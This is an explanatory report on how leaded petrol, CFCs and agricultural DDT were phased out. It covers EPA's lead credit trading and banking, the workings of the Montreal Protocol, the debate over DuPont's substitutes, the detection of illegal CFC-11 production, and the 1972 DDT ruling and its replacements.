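EPA postponed the first limits until October 1979. The limits applied to the average lead content of all the petrol a refiner made, so it could comply by making more unleaded fuel. If half its output was unleaded, the other half could contain one gram of lead per gallon. Small refineries had looser limits, up to 2.65 grams per gallon for the smallest.

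In 1981 the Reagan administration considered relaxing the programme. Manufacturers of the additive argued that the rules were unnecessary because lead was disappearing anyway, and small refiners complained that they could not meet the deadlines. But the public opposed the idea, and many large refiners eventually did too. Loeb explains in *Leading the Charge* that companies that had already bought equipment to make high-octane unleaded petrol did not want the government to excuse competitors that had not.

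EPA tightened the programme in 1982 instead. The new limit of 1.1 grams per gallon was higher than 0.5, but it applied to leaded petrol alone, so a refiner could no longer offset the lead in it by making more unleaded fuel. To help small refineries, the agency also let companies trade. A refinery that used too much lead could pay another to add some of that lead to its own total, provided the two together stayed within the limit for the quarter. In this made-up example, refinery B pays refinery A to take on 10 million grams of lead.

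| One quarter, with a limit of 1.1 grams per leaded gallon | Refinery A | Refinery B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol made | 100 million gallons | 20 million gallons |
| Lead used | 80 million grams (0.8 per gallon) | 32 million grams (1.6 per gallon) |
| Lead allowed | 110 million grams | 22 million grams |
| Adjustment after the trade | +10 million grams | −10 million grams |
| Lead reported | 90 million grams (0.9 per gallon) | 22 million grams (1.1 per gallon) |

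Credits then usually cost less than a cent a gram, so refinery B would pay under $100,000 and could put off buying new equipment. Refinery A would earn money for cutting its lead further than required. Trading was worse for the environment in a case like this, though. The two refineries would use 112 million grams of lead, compared with 102 million if each had to comply alone and A made no other change.

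In 1985 refiners could also save unused credits for later, which EPA called banking. Suppose A made 100 million gallons late that year with 0.3 grams of lead each, when the limit was 0.5. It would bank 20 million grams. Early in 1986, with the limit down to 0.1, it could make another 100 million gallons at 0.3 grams and cover the excess from its bank. Over the two quarters it would use 60 million grams, the same as without banking, but it would have three more months to install equipment. Refiners banked 10.6 billion grams in all, more than EPA had forecast. Newell and Rogers estimate that this saved them over $225 million. Banked credits expired at the end of 1987.

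The scheme also attracted unexpected participants, who blended alcohol into leaded petrol. The limit was a ratio of lead to petrol, so adding alcohol lowered the ratio and earned them credits to sell. By early 1985, 300 blenders, mostly large filling stations, were reporting trades, and a year later there were about 600. Their reports were full of errors. Other traders claimed credits for petrol they had never made, and a false credit could be resold several times before EPA found it. EPA began auditing refineries, and in 1987 it issued 17 violation notices proposing more than $54 million in penalties.

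### The 1985 cut

By 1984 the use of lead in petrol was falling more slowly than EPA had expected. In 1982 the agency had forecast that refiners would use 21.4 billion grams in 1988, but its new estimate was 35.7 billion, according to its announcement of the next cut (EPA, 1985). One reason was that some drivers were putting leaded petrol in cars built for unleaded, which ruined their catalytic converters. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, the agency's economic analysis (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), put the share of such cars at 15.5 per cent. Leaded petrol was about seven cents a gallon cheaper.

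The analysis compared the cost of making octane in other ways with the expected benefits of a limit of 0.1 grams. These were the estimates for 1986, in 1983 dollars:

| Item | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Treatment and remedial teaching avoided for children | 600 |
| Less illness and death from high blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59 | 5,897 |
| Less pollution from damaged converters | 222 |
| Lower car maintenance and fuel costs | 1,101 |
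| **Total benefits** | **7,821** |
| **Extra refining costs** | **608** |

Three quarters of the estimated benefits were based on research on blood pressure, which was so new that EPA decided not to rely on it. Without that research, the estimated benefits were still about three times the cost. The estimate for children was conservative because it covered only those with more than 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, but it still nearly matched the whole cost of refining.

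In March 1985 EPA announced that the limit on lead in petrol would fall from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in July and 0.1 in January 1986. It did not ban lead entirely because lead also protected the valves in some older engines. EPA had concluded from three studies that these engines needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams per gallon, according to *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996, by which time it made up only 0.6 per cent of sales.

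### The last 117 countries

Japan was the first country to ban leaded petrol completely. Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* dates the ban to 1986, though other accounts say 1980. Leaded petrol was still in use in 117 countries in 2002, when UNEP formed the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles with partners from government, industry and campaign groups.

Countries that imported their petrol could switch by ordering unleaded, but those with their own refineries had to alter them. The partnership used the importers to put pressure on the refiners. In East Africa, its staff went first to Kenya's neighbours (Lobet, 2021, *Finally, the end of leaded gas*). Rwanda, Burundi, Uganda and Tanzania then told Kenya that they would buy elsewhere unless its refinery supplied unleaded fuel. Oil engineers in the partnership designed modifications for individual African refineries.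 UNEP also paid for blood tests in Ghana and Kenya, which found dangerous levels of lead in children. All of sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded petrol by 2006.

Drivers in many countries had heard that unleaded petrol would damage older cars. The British company Octel, later Innospec, encouraged this belief. Peter Newman, a campaigner and academic writing in the Koretsky and Stegmaier volume, quotes a 1995 Octel brochure advising that only cars with catalytic converters should ever use unleaded petrol. The worry had some basis, since EPA itself cautioned about valves, but owners could fit harder ones. UNEP published a study to counter the wider claim.

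In 2010 Innospec, by then thought to be the last maker of tetraethyl lead for petrol, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive. A British court fined it $12.7 million over the Indonesian payments. Rob de Jong, who led UNEP's campaign, believes the Indonesian bribes were meant to leave refineries with a stockpile, which would give them a reason to encourage demand for leaded fuel.

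By 2016 only Algeria, Yemen and Iraq were still using leaded petrol. Algeria's government announced in September 2020 that the state oil company would stop making it. Over the next ten months the country cleaned its storage tanks and distribution network, and sales ended in July 2021. UNEP credits the partnership with helping 86 countries switch to unleaded petrol.

### Health evidence or the converter?

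In the United States, most of the reduction in lead tonnage came from the catalytic converter, as new cars that needed unleaded petrol replaced older ones that burned leaded. Newell and Rogers cite an internal EPA study from 1989 that attributed about 36 per cent of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988 to the limits on refineries, and the rest to this turnover of cars. The limits still kept more than half a million tons of lead out of the air. By 1981 they had brought lead use down to a level that turnover alone would not have reached until about 1987, so many children were exposed to less lead in early childhood.

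The two causes are hard to separate completely. EPA justified the 1985 cut partly as a way to protect converters, so not all of the 36 per cent can be attributed to the evidence on lead and health. But that evidence helped to defeat the attempt to relax the rules in 1982, and it was the main reason for removing lead from fuel for older cars, which had no converter to protect.

Health evidence had more influence in the later campaign. Luc Gnacadja, then Benin's environment minister, decided to act after one briefing, which included an estimate that leaded petrol was costing the country 1.2 per cent of its national income. But Benin could order unleaded petrol from abroad partly because rich countries had spent two decades making it for cars with catalytic converters. A minister with the same evidence in 1970 would have had far fewer places to buy unleaded petrol.

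Some small piston-engined aircraft were still burning leaded fuel in 2022, after sales of leaded petrol for cars had ended worldwide. These aircraft have no catalytic converters, which cars need to meet emission limits and which lead disables. The American ban of 1996 exempted them, along with racing cars, farm machinery and boats. Newman names leaded aviation fuel as the campaigners' next target.

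## How were CFCs phased out, and did the ban hold?

American spray cans released 511 million pounds (about 232,000 tonnes) of fluorocarbon gases, mostly CFCs, in 1973. By 1977, before any federal ban had begun, the figure had dropped to about 300 million pounds, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Many Americans had stopped buying CFC sprays after Molina and Rowland's warning in 1974.

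### The aerosol ban and the industry's resistance

Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up, because hydrocarbon gases worked as propellants and cost less, and some products needed only a hand pump. SC Johnson, which makes household cleaners and polishes, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. SC Johnson and Gillette then advertised against rival sprays that still used them, as Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) recount in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*.

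In March 1978 three US federal agencies ordered an end to non-essential CFC sprays. Manufacturers had to stop making them by 15 December and stop shipping them between states by 15 April 1979, according to the trade journal article *Chlorofluorocarbon phaseout begins*. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of the three agencies, listed asthma inhalers, a mine-safety device and some insect sprays among the essential uses that could continue. Canada and Sweden also banned CFC sprays, but most of Europe did not.

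Companies with more to lose resisted. CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper ads questioning the science, and the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, said that industries relying on the chemicals contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) note in *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy, that the company also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

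In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the controls to refrigeration, foam and other uses, which had no cheap alternatives. Producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the plan, and they soon had the advantage. The public had lost interest once the sprays were gone, and the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, disliked new regulation. The US National Academy of Sciences also lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. Refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam used more CFCs every year, and by 1986 world production was back at its mid-1970s level.

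### How the Montreal Protocol works

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the case for wider controls. Governments had just signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them only to research and cooperation. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to the convention. They agreed to cut certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998 and to freeze halons, gases used in some fire extinguishers, in 1992, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993).

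The treaty limits each country's production and consumption of CFCs, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. Without the limit on consumption, a government could close its own factories and import the same chemicals. The limits apply to the combined total for a group of CFCs, weighted by how much ozone each destroys, so a country can begin with whichever uses are cheapest to replace. Production was far easier to supervise than use, since fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated it, while CFCs were in millions of kitchens and cars.

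Countries that stayed out of the treaty faced trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and could later ban imports of goods containing CFCs or made with them. This removed much of the advantage of refusing to sign and undercutting members. The restrictions also affected developing countries, because many factories using CFCs there belonged to multinational companies based in member countries or exported to those countries. By 2009 every member state of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

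Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could follow a later schedule, which ended CFC production and consumption in 2010. They had argued that they should not have to pay for a problem they had not caused, since industrialised countries used more than 80 per cent of all CFCs. But their own use was growing fast, and the treaty would have failed if they had refused to join. In 1990 the industrialised countries set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs of switching. A refrigerator factory, for example, can claim for the equipment it needs to change its refrigerant, but not for its ordinary running costs. The industrialised countries also promised to help developing countries get the technology, though they did not oblige chemical companies to license their patents.

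Where no alternative is good enough, exemptions for "essential uses" allow small amounts of production to continue after a deadline. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* explains that each government must report its figures every year and license imports and exports.

Members can tighten the treaty by amendment or by adjustment. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, according to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. Bringing forward the deadline for a chemical already on the list requires only an adjustment. Members can adopt an adjustment at their regular meetings, by vote if they cannot agree, and it binds all of them without further ratification. Between 1990 and 2016 they adopted five amendments and six rounds of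 adjustments.

| Year and meeting | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | Halve CFCs by 1998; freeze halons |
| 1990, London | End CFCs by 2000; add two chlorinated solvents; create the Multilateral Fund |
| 1992, Copenhagen | End CFCs in industrialised countries by 1996; add HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide |
| 1999, Beijing | Limit production of HCFCs as well as their use |
| 2007, Montreal | Bring forward the end of HCFCs |
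| 2016, Kigali | Phase down HFCs |

The limits became stricter partly because some uses of CFCs proved much easier to replace than companies had said. Electronics manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113 and called it essential, and the US military, their largest customer, specified it in its contracts. But in 1988 AT&T and a smaller firm, Petroferm, announced that a natural product could replace it, and other companies redesigned their processes so that boards needed no cleaning. World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005).

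Falkner argues that decisions like these influenced the treaty as much as it influenced industry. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, gives more weight to the first agreement. She argues that a modest but binding cut made companies look for alternatives, which lowered the expected cost of the next cut. The electronics case fits both arguments, since the manufacturers started looking for alternatives only after governments had signed, and their success then made a complete ban easier to negotiate.

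### Did DuPont already have substitutes?

In September 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol was signed, DuPont dropped its opposition to international controls. A common explanation is that the company had substitutes ready and wanted governments to create a market for them. If so, the protocol offers little guidance on hazards that have no ready replacement.

The company had a commercial motive. It owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, but the business had become a poor one. The aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity, and CFC prices there had not risen in real terms for over a decade. European producers had kept their aerosol customers, and Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban. A treaty would bind European producers too. Replacement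 chemicals would be harder to make than CFCs, so fewer companies could compete and margins would be higher.

DuPont was much less ready with products. It had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and stopped around 1981, when the threat of regulation receded. In its 1986 statement, DuPont said that several compounds could replace CFCs in some uses but not all. One of them, CFC-22 (later renamed HCFC-22), was already in large-scale production, although refrigerator makers would need new equipment to use it more widely. The others still needed toxicity tests and factories. The company thought that, with the right incentives, it could supply alternatives in volume in roughly five years. At that stage it supported only mild controls, in the form of a limit on worldwide emissions while research continued.

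In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), Edward Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of the negotiations, rejects the claim that substitutes were ready. He says that DuPont did no further research between about 1980 and 1986, that American producers protested loudly at the 50 per cent cut, and that the important technical advances began in early 1988. He traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article in *International Environmental Affairs*, based on interviews with executives at DuPont's British rival ICI. James Maxwell co-wrote an article on Britain's response to ozone depletion in that journal that year. By 1997 he and Briscoe described DuPont's progress on substitutes as "limited".

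The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. thinks Parson goes too far. In a reply reproduced in the blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011), he points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. It also applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives shortly before and after the treaty. A former lawyer for the car-parts trade, writing anonymously to the blog, remembered that his industry knew in 1987 that substitutes existed, would cost more and would probably work less well in car air conditioners.

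Dugoua used patent records to test whether companies had been hiding a breakthrough. She counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes and compared them with patents on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987 the substitutes appeared in few patents, and the number was not rising. Afterwards it rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, or by 135 per cent under another statistical method. She argues that companies holding back finished inventions would have rushed to patent them once the treaty was signed, but the count grew gradually.

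This is good evidence against a stockpile of secret inventions, but it cannot show how far ahead DuPont was. The company's 1980 patent was public, and a simple count of patents gives it no more weight than a minor one. Some of the later patents were also for new uses of the chemicals. The most cited included patents for medicines, such as an asthma spray propelled by HFC-134a.

On 15 March 1988 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company hardly needed to, because it had been moving towards substitutes since 1986. But it could not yet supply the main substitute, HFC-134a. The industry did not expect to make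 HFC-134a commercially before 1993, although by 1989 DuPont was promising it for the end of 1990. DuPont spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, and shared the cost of toxicity testing with its competitors.

DuPont, then, had promising chemicals and good reason to expect that it could turn them into products, but it had not yet done so. Having these candidates made it more confident than a company with none. Without the prospect of regulation, though, it would have had little reason to continue, because customers would not pay several times as much for a chemical that did the same job.

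### From HCFCs to HFCs

The new chemicals were close relatives of the old ones. CFC-12, the standard refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32:

CCl₂F₂ (CFC-12) → CHClF₂ (HCFC-22) → CH₂F₂ (HFC-32)

Because the hydrogen makes the molecules less stable, many break down before they reach the ozone layer. HCFCs still carry some chlorine that far, but HFCs contain none.

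HCFCs were available first, and the 1987 treaty did not control them. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon become unacceptable, but companies and officials in North America and Europe wanted something that worked in existing equipment. DuPont planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, and argued that refrigerator makers would otherwise use CFCs for longer. This was a reasonable concern, because the use of ozone-depleting chemicals in refrigeration and air conditioning was still rising, from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. Even so, Congress voted in 1990 for an eventual ban on HCFC-22, and the treaty members added HCFCs to the list of controlled substances in 1992.

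Household refrigerators could also use hydrocarbons. In 1992 the environmental group Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that used them. Larger German companies campaigned against the design, then adopted it when customers wanted it, and by 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90 per cent of the German household market. But hydrocarbons are flammable, and American safety rules effectively kept them out of the US market. Falkner also blames the close ties between chemical companies and refrigerator makers, who tended to wait for a new fluid from their usual suppliers. Large commercial systems in both Europe and America continued to use HCFCs and HFCs.

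HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. CFCs also warm the climate, by about 4,750 to 13,900 times as much as carbon dioxide per tonne, so replacing them with HFCs often reduced the warming from each unit of equipment. But HFC use was growing quickly, and in 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to phase HFCs down. They used the ozone treaty for a climate problem because it already had the right reporting rules, trade controls and fund, and had covered the same industries for almost 30 years.

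Andersen and colleagues estimate that only 15 per cent of former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals were switched to HFCs or other fluorinated chemicals. In the remaining 85 per cent, users changed to a different kind of technology, contained the chemicals better or did without the product. DuPont had expected some of this, but not that the electronics industry would stop buying fluorinated solvents.

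### The CFCs still in foam and refrigerators

Ending production did not end emissions, because equipment and buildings still contained CFCs. The CFCs that remain in products and have not yet escaped are called a bank. Most of the CFC-11 bank is in insulating foam, which holds the gas in tiny closed bubbles. A typical insulation board loses about 6 per cent of its gas during manufacture and about 1 per cent a year in use. If builders demolish the wall after 50 years, roughly half the gas or more is still in the foam.

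Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise*, modelled these products from manufacture to landfill. They estimate that the world's bank of CFC-11 peaked at about 2 million tonnes around 1995 and had shrunk to 1.04 million tonnes by 2015. A simple relation connects a bank to emissions in any year:

Emissions = (release fraction × bank) + losses from new production

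Without any illegal production, their model gives average emissions of 43,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2018. Using the 2015 bank, the release fraction is therefore 43,000 ÷ 1,040,000, or about 4.1 per cent. Now suppose that someone secretly makes 25,000 tonnes a year and sells it for foam. Liu and colleagues estimate that 3,000 to 8,000 tonnes of this would escape each year:

(0.041 × 1,040,000) + 3,000 to 8,000 = about 46,000 to 51,000 tonnes

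The other 17,000 to 22,000 tonnes would join the bank and escape later, so emissions would continue after the secret factory had closed.

With no new production, the bank would lose 43,000 tonnes and fall to 997,000. At the same release fraction, emissions would be about 41,000 tonnes the following year and should keep falling after that. If emissions rise, either someone is making more CFC-11 or old products are releasing it faster, perhaps because more of them are being scrapped.

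The Montreal Protocol does not require anyone to recover the CFCs still held in foam and equipment. Assuming a moderate amount of illegal production in the 2010s, Liu and colleagues expect about 980,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to escape between 2025 and 2100, with a range of 600,000 to 1.5 million. These emissions would warm the climate as much as 4.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If every country had started collecting discarded foam in 2025 and destroying 85 per cent of the CFC-11 in it, this would have cut total emissions by about half. Starting in 2030 would cut them by 42 per cent.

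### Tracing illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 lasts about 52 years on average in the atmosphere, so roughly 2 per cent of it breaks down each year. Scientists can therefore estimate world emissions by measuring how quickly the concentration falls. If it falls by less than 2 per cent a year, new emissions must be making up the difference.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and that the decline then slowed by about half. They calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might account for as much as half of the apparent increase. But the difference in concentration between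 the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a source in the north. The team thought unreported production was the most likely explanation.

A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which record higher concentrations when the wind blows from a polluted region. They combined the readings with weather models to work out where the air had picked up the gas.

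Chinese authorities began inspecting manufacturers in 2018. According to Liu and colleagues, inspectors found that ten small companies, out of 1,172 that made polyethers, an ingredient of foam, had used some CFC-11. They seized 29.9 tonnes of illegally made CFC-11 and 177.6 tonnes of raw materials. The seized CFC-11 equalled only about a day and a half of the extra emissions, so the inspections can have uncovered only a small part of the trade. Even so, measurements published in 2021 showed that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 tonnes below the annual average for 2014 to 2017 and slightly below the level before the rise. Global emissions also fell. The rise was brief enough that it probably did not substantially delay the recovery of the ozone layer.

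Researchers still dispute how much of the rise came from old products. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier researchers overestimated illegal production by assuming that foam lasts for a fixed time and releases its gas evenly. Chinese CFC-11 went mainly into appliances, which have shorter lives than buildings, and the amount in discarded products rose from 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to 10,000 in 2014. In their model, this increase alone raises Chinese emissions from 8,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to 11,000 in 2014–2018. CFC-11 leaking from old products may also explain high readings over Belgium and parts of neighbouring countries, where nobody has found evidence of illegal production.

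An increase of 3,000 tonnes is less than half the 7,000 that Rigby and colleagues traced to eastern China alone. The model's results also depend heavily on how much gas escapes when people scrap a product, and published estimates of that share range from 20 to 100 per cent. Even at the top of its range, the model gives global emissions of 56,000 tonnes a year, compared with about 69,000 from atmospheric measurements.

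The speed of the later decline is even harder to explain with banks. Old refrigerators do not stop leaking within two years, and in the model Chinese emissions fall only from 11,000 tonnes in 2017 to 10,000 in 2019. Emissions of two other chemicals also suggest new production. Carbon tetrachloride is the raw material for CFC-11, and factories often make CFC-12 along with CFC-11. Emissions of both chemicals from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, then fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. This order would be expected if the factories closed first and foam made with their CFC-11 kept leaking for a while.

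Liu and colleagues accept that some illegal production took place. Their middle scenario assumes a total of 135,000 tonnes from 2013 to 2018, whereas the treaty's technical panel estimated between 320,000 and 700,000. Both figures depend on guesses about how much of the gas is still in the foam.

The treaty's reporting system had not detected any of this, because governments report their own production, and a factory that hides its output from the government does not appear in the figures. The evidence came from research stations that had been measuring the atmosphere for decades, and even then it took years to emerge. Emissions began to rise around 2012 or 2013. Montzka's group presented the slowdown at scientific meetings in 2016, while still considering whether a change in air circulation was responsible, and published its conclusion in May 2018.

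Rigby's team could trace part of the gas because the monitoring stations at Gosan and Hateruma are downwind of eastern China. Large parts of the world have no station close enough to trace emissions this way. Liu and colleagues attribute 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to China and say the network is too sparse to trace the rest to any region.

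## Why was DDT banned on farms but kept for malaria control?

The Montreal Protocol set out to end nearly every use of CFCs, but governments ended only one of DDT's two main uses. They banned farmers from spraying it on crops and let malaria programmes keep spraying it on the inside walls of houses.

### Two uses of one insecticide

DDT breaks down very slowly, and half of it can remain in soil after ten years. This makes it damaging on farms, because rain washes treated soil into rivers, where the chemical builds up in fish and then in the birds that eat them, thinning the birds' eggshells. The same persistence is useful on house walls, where many malaria mosquitoes rest after biting someone, because a single spraying can go on killing them for six months or more.

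A cotton farm also needed far more DDT than a house. In 1975 Louisiana asked EPA for 2.25 million pounds of DDT to treat 450,000 acres of cotton, or five pounds an acre. South-eastern farms that used insecticides treated about 70 acres on average, so at Louisiana's rate the average farm would need 350 pounds (159 kilograms). Malaria teams use up to two grams per square metre, or up to 400 grams for a house with 200 square metres of wall and ceiling. The DDT for one cotton farm would treat about 400 houses. People living in those houses take in some of it, but much less reaches rivers and wildlife than from cotton fields.

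Cotton growers who used DDT to protect their harvests could usually buy another insecticide that worked. DDT was harder to replace in malaria programmes, which used it to prevent a deadly disease, often in poor countries where the alternatives cost more and wore off sooner.

### American use fell before the ban

By the time EPA issued its ban in 1972, American use of DDT was far below its peak, according to *DDT* (1975), a review of the ban the agency prepared for Congress.

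| Year | Used in the United States (million pounds) | Exported (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 57.6 | 7.9 |
| 1959 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| 1963 | 61.2 | 113.8 |
| 1966 | 46.7 | 90.9 |
| 1969 | 30.3 | 82.1 |
| 1972 | 22.0 | 35.4 |

The last figure for American use is uncertain, because other EPA documents give only 12 or 13 million pounds for the early 1970s. On either estimate, at least 70 per cent of the decline in use from its peak came before the ban.

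EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) gives four reasons for the fall in DDT use: insects had become resistant, better insecticides had appeared, the public was worried, and governments had imposed restrictions. It does not say how much each contributed, but the dates suggest that restrictions played little part in the early decline. Use had already fallen by 41 per cent, or 32 million pounds, by 1966, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which then regulated pesticides, made its first cancellations in November 1967. USDA had been cutting back its own spraying since 1958, but those programmes had averaged less than a million pounds a year, so the cuts explain little of the fall.

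Resistance develops because spraying kills the susceptible insects and leaves the few that can survive the chemical to breed. Cotton growers at first responded by spraying more heavily and more often, which favoured the resistant insects even more. The sprays also killed predators that had kept the numbers of other pests down. When growers sprayed for boll weevils, for example, they often ended up with more bollworms.

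By 1972 an annual conference of cotton entomologists had listed eight pests as resistant to DDT in at least one state, and the bollworm was resistant in twelve. The conference still recommended DDT against only three of 21 cotton pests, and it had alternatives for all three. Cotton accounted for more than 80 per cent of the DDT used in the country, so DDT was becoming less effective in its main use.

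### *Silent Spring*, the lawsuits and the hearing

Scientists had warned about DDT since the mid-1940s, but it became a national issue only when Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962. Between 1963 and 1969, four government committees recommended phasing it out. USDA cancelled some uses, including those against house flies and on many food crops, but not its use on cotton.

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) used the courts to force a decision. Its founders had begun with a suit in Suffolk County, New York. They showed that ospreys there were breeding poorly and their unhatched eggs contained high concentrations of DDT, according to EDF's *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar*. In 1970 the D.C. Circuit ruled that EDF had the right to challenge USDA's failure to cancel DDT's remaining uses.

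In January 1971 the court ordered EPA, which had just taken over pesticide regulation, to start cancelling DDT's registrations. USDA had already found "substantial questions" about DDT's safety, and the court held that this required a formal inquiry (Environmental Law Reporter, *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus*, 1971). Cancellation was slow because manufacturers could demand a hearing and keep selling in the meantime. EPA could have suspended sales at once, but it saw no imminent hazard. The Environmental Defense Fund sued again, and the court told EPA to reconsider, but the agency reached the same conclusion (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974).

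The hearing began in August 1971 at the request of 31 companies that made DDT products, and 125 expert witnesses testified over seven months. In April 1972 the examiner, Edmund Sweeney, recommended that most of the contested uses continue, including use on cotton. According to Jim Easter's *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* (2007), a blog post that compares Sweeney's opinion with EPA's final order, Sweeney saw no evidence that DDT caused birth defects or mutations in people, and he thought the evidence on cancer inconclusive. He accepted that DDT could harm fish and build up in food chains, but judged that its value to farming outweighed the damage.

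William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, overruled Sweeney on 14 June 1972. Sweeney's opinion was a recommendation, and Easter shows that Ruckelshaus quoted it at length in his order and explained where he disagreed, although defenders of DDT often say that he ignored his own judge. Ruckelshaus gave more weight to the evidence of harm, including liver tumours in mice, while acknowledging that there were no adequate studies of cancer in people. He also measured the benefit differently, reasoning that if another product could protect the cotton, growers would lose little by giving up DDT, and keeping it would not justify even an uncertain long-term risk.

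Sweeney had come close to the same view. He wrote that growers should use less DDT on cotton as soon as effective replacements were available, but he did not think the evidence yet justified a ban. The two men disagreed mainly about whether the existing replacements were good enough.

The order ended nearly all use on crops from 31 December 1972 but exempted public health uses, quarantine and exports. Ruckelshaus said that a health official, like a doctor, needs a choice of treatments, and repeated an earlier promise that EPA would not "presume to regulate the felt necessities of other countries". EPA gave growers of onions, sweet peppers and stored sweet potatoes a chance to prove that they still needed DDT, but cancelled the last farm registrations in April 1973.

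The industry appealed to have the order overturned, and EDF appealed to have it extended to the exempted uses. In December 1973 the D.C. Circuit upheld the order in full, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1973). The judges had to decide only whether substantial evidence supported Ruckelshaus's decision, which is an easier test to meet than showing that it was the best one.

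An October 1972 change in the law also let EPA allow emergency use of a cancelled pesticide. In 1974 the Forest Service used DDT under this rule against an outbreak of tussock moths in north-western forests. A year later, EPA rejected Louisiana's request to use DDT on cotton.

### Why the replacements endangered farm workers

Methyl parathion, an organophosphate insecticide, was the main substitute for DDT on crops. Organophosphates disable an enzyme that switches off nerve signals, in people as well as insects. A worker can absorb a dangerous dose through the skin, and severe poisoning stops the breathing muscles. DDT had little immediate effect on the people who sprayed it, but organophosphates break down much faster than DDT and do not build up in the food chain.

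Replacing DDT therefore reduced a long-term risk to wildlife, and perhaps to the public, but increased an immediate risk to farm workers. Ruckelshaus knew this, and witnesses at the hearing had described four deaths when farmers began using methyl parathion on tobacco. He delayed the ban by six months so that officials could train farmers, and the EPA spent about $2 million on a programme called Project Safeguard, aimed mainly at small cotton growers in the South.

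He justified the exchange by arguing that users could avoid most poisonings by following the label, whereas no amount of care could stop DDT from persisting. In his view, a farmer should not escape the consequences of his carelessness by exposing everyone else to a lasting hazard. This argument fits a farmer who does his own spraying better than it fits hired workers, who may have no say in which chemical the farm uses or when they enter a treated field. EPA later addressed part of this problem by requiring protective clothing for anyone entering a field within 48 hours of spraying with certain organophosphates.

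EPA's 1975 review found no sign that the ban had caused a surge in poisonings. Many growers had already been mixing DDT with methyl parathion, and total use of methyl parathion and its close relative, ethyl parathion, fell slightly in 1973 and 1974. But the agency admitted that its accident records were too poor for a firm conclusion. The best records came from California and Florida, which had used little DDT.

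The replacements also cost more. EPA estimated that the ban added $7.75 million a year to the cost of growing cotton, including about $600 for each of some 10,000 farms in the worst-affected region. The highest estimate at the hearing had been about $54 million. But EPA was assessing its own decision, and its figure left out any effect on yields. Two states in the Mississippi Delta told the agency that their harvests would be larger with DDT.

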